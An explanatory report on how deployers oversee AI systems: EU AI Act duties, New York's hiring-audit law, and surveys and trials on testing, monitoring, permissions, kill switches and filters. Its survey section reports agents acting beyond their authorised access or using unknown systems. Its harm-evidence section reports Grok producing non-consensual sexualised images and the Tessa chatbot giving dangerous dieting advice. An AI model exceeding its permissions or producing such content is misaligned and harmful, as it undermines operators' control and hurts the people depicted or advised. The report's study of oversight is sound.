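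Insurers can also use an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests about AI exclusions. They also want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers. Until the position on exclusions is clear, a deployer may not know whether its ordinary liability policy covers its chatbot's mistakes.

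The airline should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers wrong advice and wrong payments by software. Even a policy that doesn't exclude them may be of little use for small errors. If the insurer pays only the part of each claim above 5,000 dollars, the airline would pay all 65,000 dollars for a hundred claims of 650 dollars, as in the earlier example based on Jake Moffatt's damages. Insurance is more useful for a single large loss, such as a leak of thousands of bookings.

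Some certificates now include technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. Regular retesting is useful when an assistant's model may change without notice.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

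The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" uses. These include recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An airline's customer assistant that explains baggage rules and pays capped refunds is probably not high-risk, but software the airline bought to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs would be. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission would still treat that software as high-risk if a recruiter took part in the decision.

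The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of the Act, in which Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

| Duty | What it could mean for the recruitment software |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Don't use it to rank pilots if the instructions limit it to cabin crew |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | A recruiter must be able to overrule a ranking and know when to |
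| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Don't feed it only applications from one country if it will rank people from several |
| Monitor the system and report problems | Tell the provider and the authorities of a risk to health, safety or rights, and stop using the system |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Store the record of each ranking |
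| Tell the people concerned | Inform applicants, and inform staff and their representatives before using such a system on employees |

The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to others, including the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A passenger's loss of a few hundred euros would probably not qualify.

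Article 26 sets no minimum for how many errors the human overseer must catch. An airline could therefore comply by appointing a trained and authorised reviewer who misses most of the mistakes, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong. It must then send the results to the authorities.

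The Act doesn't require a deployer to hire an auditor. Its requirements for outside assessment apply mainly to the providers of biometric systems and regulated products, while the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product. National authorities check the firms that do the outside assessments, and those firms may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

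Under Article 25, a company that buys an AI system takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. These duties include preparing technical documentation and declaring that the system meets the Act's requirements. An airline that told a general-purpose chatbot to score job applications would meet the last condition.

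The original provider must then supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the airline could have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, so it should read the licence before using a chatbot for a new purpose.

The Act also uses "provider" differently from everyday speech, to include any organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The legal blog Data Protection Report applies this definition to companies with their own branded chatbots. The airline is therefore probably the provider of its customer assistant, even though another company supplies the model.

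### The dates, and what already applies

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. But much of the Act already applies.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work; a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 regulation softened |
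| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system; duty to disclose deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and education |
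| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So the airline must already tell passengers that they are chatting with an AI system. How soon anyone enforces this may depend on the country. Data Protection Report noted that most member states were not on track to appoint their supervisory authorities by the August deadline.

High-risk systems in use before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could install recruitment software in 2027 and avoid the duties for years, though Legal 500 warns that a later redesign would bring the system within the Act. It adds that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if the standards are late again.

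### The position in the United States

The latest White House initiative, an accord released on 29 September 2026, is aimed at developers. It calls on AI companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai mainly criticises it for not defining who may do these assessments or what independence requires. The accord also gives the airline no duties as a deployer.

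American deployers can follow NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk or buy a private certificate. Some states and cities have binding rules on particular uses of AI. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) described New York City's rule on hiring software as the most developed audit requirement. The best evidence on whether such requirements work also comes from that rule.

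### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

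If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum and requires employers only to publish the ratio.

When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting some of them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at a firm called Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this method can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 2/18, or about 0.11.

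Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) found that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, what access the auditor needs, or how to interpret the evidence. The law requires only bias figures, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that audits also check governance and risk assessment.

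Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* counts 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit (5%) and 12 had published a notice (4%). Many of the others may not have used such a tool, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider can't tell an employer without a tool from one that is hiding its tool, so these figures don't show how many employers broke the law.

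Most of the published audits met the 0.8 rule of thumb. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in the city are fair, because an employer with a bad result had a reason to drop the tool or decide that the law didn't apply.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The city's reviewers had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among them, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the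 city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, even without enforcement. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, which the audits don't measure.

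### When an audit names the companies

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three companies' software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the paper named the companies.

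Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about a year after the original measurements, and added two companies. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

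All three companies from the first audit had released new versions and cut their error rates sharply. Amazon and Kairos, the two newcomers, had higher error rates than any of them. This suggests that the audit caused some of the improvement, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too. The companies also knew which pictures the audit had used, so part of the gain may have come from tuning their software to similar faces.

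The face-analysis companies had no control over whether they were tested or whether the results were published, and anyone with the pictures could repeat the test. New York employers controlled whether the law covered them and, in practice, whether outsiders saw an audit. An airline that wanted real pressure from outside scrutiny could let a consumer group question its AI assistant and publish the error rate, whatever the result.

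## How many deployers use these tools

Most deployers can largely decide whether outsiders learn anything about their safety checks, as New York's employers can with their hiring software. Figures on common practice therefore come mainly from surveys, many of them funded by companies that sell AI or security products. The results vary widely, largely because some questions are much easier to say yes to than others. About nine in ten organisations say they have some monitoring, or a policy, for their AI agents, but the share is usually between 15% and 35% for specific, demanding controls.

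### Testing and monitoring

The technology publication VentureBeat regularly surveys its readers about how they test AI. Its June 2026 survey had 157 respondents, all at organisations with at least 100 employees, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*. Only 8% said their organisation ran no tests before release.

Narrower questions about testing produced lower figures. In *State of Agent Engineering*, by LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, 52.4% of organisations reported running offline evaluations (tests outside live use). Harness, which sells software for releasing code, found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a failure that affected the live system, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release. Even with an excellent set of refund questions, the airline would fall outside that 19% if a manager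 could release a new version that failed them.

HFS Research found an even lower share when it surveyed 101 American quality and technology leaders for QualiZeal, a software-testing company. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports the survey but doesn't define "purpose-built", so the 15% might exclude an airline whose ordinary software testers wrote its refund questions. If both percentages are shares of all 101 leaders, about 58 organisations had generative AI in live use and about 15 had purpose-built testing. The rate among organisations with a live system could then be as high as 26%.

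The use of monitoring varies in a similar way. LangChain found that 89% of organisations could observe their agents in some way, and 62% could inspect individual steps. But in VentureBeat's June survey, 51% monitored only whether an agent was working, for example whether it responded quickly and without error messages, and 23% automatically checked whether its live answers were right. Only the second kind of monitoring could detect that the airline's assistant had confidently given a wrong refund deadline.

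Some organisations may also overestimate what their monitoring catches. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. To know whether they can, they would have to measure the share of invented answers they catch, for example by planting errors. More than half had no way to measure whether the agents that diagnose their system faults were right.

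Organisations often haven't assigned responsibility for the AI they use. In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent. In the HFS survey, 37% of organisations with AI in live use had no named function accountable for its quality.

Many organisations still rely on people to check the decisions that AI agents make. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that 919 leaders surveyed by the monitoring company Dynatrace said people verify about seven in ten of those decisions. The leaders were presumably estimating, and the experiments on human approval suggest that many of those checks would miss an error.

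### Permissions and shut-off

SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that 93% of 1,000 IT decision-makers had an agent policy covering all or most of their business. SnapLogic sells a platform for building agents. A policy can be just a document, though. Only 21% of the 3,235 business and technology leaders Deloitte surveyed in 24 countries said their organisation had a mature way of governing agents.

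Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, had the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) survey 202 IT and security leaders about specific controls. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave new agents just the access their task required. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34.2% checked an agent's permission when it tried to act, as the airline's refund tool should.

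Only 32.2% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 54.5% needed hours and manual steps. In the refund example, the loss was about 830 euros with the faster response and 40,000 with the slower one.

EMA reports that 47% of organisations could not reliably list all their agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, this group includes the 18% that kept a list by hand and the 28.2% that could see only some of their agents. The 47% figure is less alarming than it first appears because a manual list is fine for an organisation with one assistant. Such a list is much less reliable for the nearly 40% of surveyed organisations that ran more than 20 agents.

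Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI, surveyed 165 "builders", such as engineers, and 95 leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff. Among builders who said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams were prepared to support, 36% cannot disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes, according to *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026). This figure is widely quoted, but it is not a share of all 260 respondents. The group probably had 105 to 125 builders, so 36% is about 40 people.

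Even that base is doubtful. Sekuj reports that 63% of these builders had found an agent using data or systems they didn't know about, and that 70% expected to rebuild systems they had released. The same article gives the same two figures for a different group, builders in organisations where engineers alone are responsible for an agent's failures. This could be a coincidence, but the article may have mislabelled one of the groups.

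In Monte Carlo's (2026) survey, 52% of all builders and 62% of leaders said their organisation had automated rollbacks or kill switches for agents. The ten-point gap could be due to chance. These shares are higher than EMA's 32.2% partly because EMA's question also required the organisation to notice the fault within minutes. Of the builders Monte Carlo surveyed, 52% said they learned of problems from customer complaints.

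| Control | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 92% run some tests (VentureBeat, June) | 19% automatically block every bad release (Harness) |
| Monitoring | 89% can observe their agents in some way (LangChain) | 23% automatically check live answers (VentureBeat, June) |
| Permissions | 93% have a policy for all or most of the business (SnapLogic) | 34% check permission when the agent acts (EMA) |
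| Shut-off | 52% of builders report automated rollbacks or kill switches (Monte Carlo) | 32% can detect and contain a fault within minutes (EMA) |

### What counts as an incident

In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. This includes 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm and 29% who reported a measurable impact. Both figures must be shares of everyone surveyed, because they add up to 65%. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) instead presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would make it only 19% of all respondents.

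The 29% covers very different events. The answer option mentioned data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences, and TechInformed notes that EMA's report doesn't separate these events by type or severity. An agent that deleted a live database could count the same as one that sent an embarrassing email.

Other surveys used different criteria. One by the Cloud Security Alliance, with the company Token Security, also found that 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year. None of its respondents reported zero material business impact, whereas more than half of EMA's cases were near misses. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the security company Zenity, only 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. Just over a third of EMA's respondents reported no known case, but organisations that don't monitor their agents may miss cases.

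Organisations with better monitoring should find more incidents, so a high count may partly reflect good practice. Suppose agents overstep at 90% of organisations, careful and careless alike. If 80% of the affected careful organisations notice and 40% of the affected careless ones do, then 72% of all careful organisations will report a problem, compared with 36% of careless ones.

A survey by the communications company Sinch fits this explanation. It asked 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries whether they had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after release. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% had, rising to 81% among organisations with the most mature governance. Those organisations may also run more agents and so have more chances to shut one down. Either way, a rollback means someone noticed a problem and could stop the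 agent, so it is odd to count it only as a failure.

### VentureBeat's figures over time

VentureBeat has repeatedly surveyed organisations about whether an AI feature had passed their own tests and then failed in use. Kota reports that roughly 42% to 52% of those that test before release said this had happened in the previous 12 months. The individual surveys are harder to compare than that range suggests.

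| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Share with a failure | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 50% | Failures that reached customers, among all respondents |
| July | 108 | 49% | Failures that reached customers |
| August | 140 | 61% | Failures that reached customers, among organisations that test |
| October | Not given | 42% | Any failure that got past testing, among organisations that test |

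VentureBeat's June figure of 50% must be a share of all respondents, including the 8% that run no tests, because otherwise the answers don't add up to 100%. VentureBeat described it as half of the organisations that run tests, but among those the figure was about 54%. The July figure comes from the news digest Renascence, and the August one from Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. August's 61% is well outside Kota's range.

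In October, about half of the 42% said the failures had reached customers, or roughly 21% of organisations that test. The share can't have fallen from 61% to 21% in two months if both surveys asked about the previous year, because the two periods overlap by ten months. Different respondents or wording must explain most of the gap.

These percentages also don't measure how often tests fail. Suppose each new AI feature has a 5% chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer. An organisation that releases 14 features would have a 51% chance of at least one such failure. VentureBeat also counted a single incorrect output as a failure. At 100,000 conversations a month, the airline would almost certainly have had one, whether or not anyone noticed.

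In its other series, VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an agent put a code or system change into live use based on automated tests, with no human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it, and the rest of the 56% were still building towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

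The June figure was 66% of all respondents. Another 22% ruled out such changes, and if the remaining 12% had no agents, the June figure among organisations with agents would also be 75%. The lower June figure may therefore not indicate a rise before the fall. As a share of all respondents, August's figure would be 47%.

The fall does not seem to come from the larger share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This group was more willing than average to drop human review in both months, so having more of them should have raised the figure. The proportion of them willing to drop it also fell, from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that the shift was meaningful within the surveyed organisations, but the July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups, so other differences in who replied could explain the fall.

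The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys, although OpenAI was by then winding down its Evals product. The category may include other OpenAI tools, but a near doubling in a month more likely means that the two groups of respondents differed. That difference could also explain part of the fall in support for automated approval.

### Who answers, and who pays

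Sponsors can influence a survey without changing any answers, because they choose the questions and the headline. Monte Carlo announced that two-thirds of organisations release agents before they are ready to support them, but the survey question was whether teams had felt fully prepared, a standard few teams would meet. Companies that sell controls tend to publicise gaps, while SnapLogic, which sells agents, emphasised that 85% of its respondents were ready to deploy them at scale or already doing so. SnapLogic also reported that 36% thought investment was moving faster than their ability to govern and run agents.

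Because the samples are small, VentureBeat's percentages from its 157 June respondents could be off by about eight points either way even if it had chosen them at random, and those from the HFS survey of 101 people by about ten. VentureBeat's readers chose to take part, which could add an error of unknown size, since people who have had trouble with AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

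Who is surveyed matters just as much. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* says that EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. A firm still evaluating agents may have had little need for a way to shut them off quickly. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), only 95 of 1,837 respondents had agents in live use. Adoption has grown since, but a percentage of everyone surveyed can still differ widely from a percentage of those with live agents. EMA's and Monte Carlo's samples include no small deployers, such as a dental practice with a booking chatbot.

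Surveys may define "agent" differently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study, defines agents as systems that carry out multi-step tasks autonomously, with or without tools. That definition includes a program that researches and drafts a report but can't change anything, which needs much less control than an assistant that pays refunds.

The national survey of American hospitals is a useful comparison because it covers one kind of organisation and a specific practice. Its figures imply that fewer than 30% of hospitals checked their AI tools continuously for drift. Continuous checks are probably no more common among companies with customer chatbots, because many of them never learn whether the chatbot's advice was right, while hospitals can often find out whether their AI tools were right.

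## Whether the tools reduce harm

An organisation can have tests, filters and a shut-off and still harm as many customers as before. Finding out whether a tool reduces harm means comparing what happens to people with and without it, and hardly anyone has done this for a company's chatbot. Most published studies look at something easier to measure. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

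| Evidence | What the airline might learn | How much exists for tools like the airline's |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on test sets | The filter catches 95 of 100 bad messages that researchers collected | A great deal |
| Error rates in live use | The filter wrongly blocks 1% of real passengers | A few figures, mostly from companies about their own systems |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Refund complaints halved after the filter went live | A handful, mostly without a comparison group |
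| Randomised trials with harm as the outcome | Passengers who got the filter by chance lost less money than the others | Almost none |

Bengio and colleagues also call the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses a key challenge for policymakers. According to Computer Weekly, they say data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks. Without that data, nobody can tell whether harm has fallen. Yet their table of safeguards rates content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, citing a single source. That rating probably reflects how well filters stop harmful text, because the rest of the report doesn't support a claim about how many people avoided harm.

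Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *Second Key Update*, an interim edition, that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them, partly because models change so quickly.

### Test sets and live error rates

In a test set, every block counts as a success, and nobody tracks what happens to the person whose message the filter blocked. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four filters on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the high-risk questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 46% of the high-risk questions and 0.2% of the harmless ones. For the other two filters, the paper's counts give a recall (the share of high-risk questions blocked) one to four percentage points below the percentages it reports.

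The filters sharply reduced harmful answers, but often by blocking almost mechanically instead of directing people to safe help. For example, someone who is refused an answer about doubling a dose still has to decide what to do.

Researchers have also used a test set to evaluate a fix for a chatbot failure. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. On 29 May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published evidence that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA suspended the chatbot the next day.

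Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, built a substitute for the Tessa chatbot on a small language model and compared several safeguards for it. Another model wrote 100 test prompts, half seeking dieting advice and half harmless.

| Protection | Dangerous prompts blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Strict instructions to the model | 11 |
| A list of forbidden words and number patterns | 26 |
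| A second model call that judges each draft reply | 50 |
| One call that writes the reply and a safety verdict together | 50 |

In the last method, the software discards the reply if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable. This used fewer resources than a separate judge, taking 1.2 times as long as no protection and using 1.5 times as many tokens. The paper also tested a judge that read only the question, but it gives the number of prompts blocked as 47 in the text and 50 in the table.

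The results are too limited to support Reddy and Reddy's conclusion that a light safety layer could have prevented the incident. A method that blocks 50 out of 50 prompts could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. The researchers recorded how many harmless prompts each method blocked but didn't publish the figures, so over-blocking could explain the perfect scores. They say Tessa followed a script and wasn't a generative model, so they tested the fix on a different kind of system. The tests also didn't involve anyone with an eating disorder.

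Figures from live use, such as Uber's, at least involve real customers. The delivery company DoorDash makes a bigger claim about its driver-support chatbot. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that a guardrail reduced invented answers by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%.

The reported 90% cut in invented answers comes without the original rates, the number of conversations or the counting method. Invented answers could have fallen from 10% of replies to 1%, or from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the guardrail did the counting, neither rate would include the invented answers it missed.

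DoorDash's check could easily miss some errors. It first compares each reply with the company's help articles, and only replies that differ too much go to a language model for closer review. In the airline's case, "you can apply after travelling" and "you cannot apply after travelling" are nearly the same text, so a check like this might pass the wrong one.

### Before and after

DoorDash has also published a before-and-after figure for harm itself. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes filters that screen messages, pictures and calls between drivers and customers, and reports 50% fewer low- and medium-severity safety incidents since launch. The filters work much like those on a chatbot, although people write these messages.

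The figure measures the right outcome, but it comes without dates, counts or a comparison group, and it leaves out severe incidents. SafeChat also lets drivers cancel an abusive customer's order, and staff can suspend repeat offenders, so the filters may account for only part of the drop. Companies also tend to launch such systems after a bad period, when incidents often fall anyway.

Outsiders measured a much larger case in January 2026, when the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. On 8 January X limited image-making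 to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly.

The content of the images also changed. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of the images it sampled around the new year showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%. X did not announce its block on such images until 15 January. The paywall, unannounced changes to the filters and fading interest could all have contributed to the fall, and there was no comparable group of users unaffected by X's changes.

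Grok also kept making sexualised images after the number posted publicly fell. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website. Reuters reporters then asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise photographs of themselves and one another, often warning it that the person hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a fall that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so better safeguards were possible. Similarly, an airline that fixed its website chat but not its phone app could see website complaints fall while the harm continued.

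Harm can also move to places the organisation doesn't control. MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in 2025 as the United States was making it a federal crime to share such images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other forums. It compared their sections for such images with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the forums' other pornographic sections used to estimate what would have happened without these events.

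Users of the three forums shared and requested more of the fake images. Measuring only the closed site would have missed this increase and made the closure look completely successful. Total harm may still have fallen, because the closed site's traffic disappeared. The study can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure.

### Trials that randomised people

In October 2023, the makers of Woebot, an app that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, randomly assigned 160 American adults to a rules-based version (79 people) or one that used a language model (81 people). Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports the results after two weeks.

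The generative version had several guardrails. One filter kept messages about self-harm away from the language model, and others caught off-topic messages and harmful content. The model's instructions also barred it from diagnosing anyone or giving medical advice. Two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the rules. Users were about equally satisfied with both versions.

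The trial can't show what the guardrails prevented, because everyone with the generative version had them and the other group's version generated no text to check. Measuring the guardrails' effect would require a third group using the language model without guardrails. An ethics committee would probably refuse to allow that for a mental-health app.

The trial was also too small to establish safety. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but with 81 people, the true rate could have been as high as 3.6%. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year, and the language models it used are long out of date.

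A reply could also be bad without breaking a rule. One user said only that they were hungover, and Woebot answered that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because no guardrail forbade making light of heavy drinking.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of AI advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

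A filter checked every reply, and the software replaced any reply the filter flagged as harmful. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one of these. Everyone had the filter, so the trial shows how many messages it stopped, but not whether those 22 people would have come to harm.

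Luettgau and colleagues did randomise one safeguard, a set of safety-oriented instructions to the model. The instructions made no detectable difference to the rate of harmful replies or to well-being, and the researchers conclude that they have limited impact on safety. But only 22 people were affected, so the trial would probably have missed even a halving of the rate of harmful replies.

About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Yet their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies, and right after the conversation it was slightly worse. Between 6% and 8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety.

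The transcripts had almost no faults, and nothing in them showed that the advice wasn't helping. A clean transcript score is therefore not evidence of a good outcome. If the airline's passengers follow advice at a similar rate, most of those given a wrong refund deadline will act on it.

The closest thing to a randomised trial of whether a safeguard reduces harm took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes practised mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group used only textbooks and notes, another also had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints but didn't reveal the answer (KQED, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*).

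| Group | Practice problems, compared with textbook group | Later test without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave only hints | 127% better | About the same |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the paper on this trial, concludes that the safeguards largely removed the harm. This is good evidence that restricting an application can protect its users, but it comes from one school and an older model. It is also weak evidence about filters, because the restriction changed how the chatbot taught. The practice scores, which a software company would see in its own records, made the ordinary chatbot look helpful even though it harmed learning.

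No published trial seems to have switched a filter on for a random half of a company's customers and compared how many in each half came to harm.

### How large a decisive trial would be

Suppose the airline's assistant gives a seriously wrong answer once in 10,000 conversations, and the airline wants to know whether a new filter halves that rate. It assigns passengers at random to two equal groups, one with the filter and one without. The number of conversations each group needs is:

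n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the error rate without the filter and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the filter really does halve the error rate. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, n is about 470,000 conversations per group. The trial therefore needs about 940,000 in total, which is over nine months of the airline's traffic.

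In those conversations, the airline should expect only about 47 serious errors without the filter and 24 with it. The trial takes so long because errors are rare and small counts vary a lot by chance. To detect a halving of the error rate, the number of conversations each group needs is roughly 47 divided by the rate without the filter.

| Serious errors without the filter | Conversations per group | Time at 100,000 conversations a month |
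|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | Over 9 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | Nearly 8 years |

Smaller effects also take longer to detect. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a trial would need less than three months to test a filter that prevented 84% of errors, but well over three years to test one that prevented a quarter.

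These times hold only if the airline finds every error. Reading 940,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 47,000 hours, so the airline would have to use a tool to flag possible errors. If the tool caught 60% of the errors, the trial would take almost 16 months. The tool also has to work differently from the filter on trial, because if both missed the same errors, the filter would look better than it is. The provider may also replace the model before the trial ends.

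### Running the filter silently

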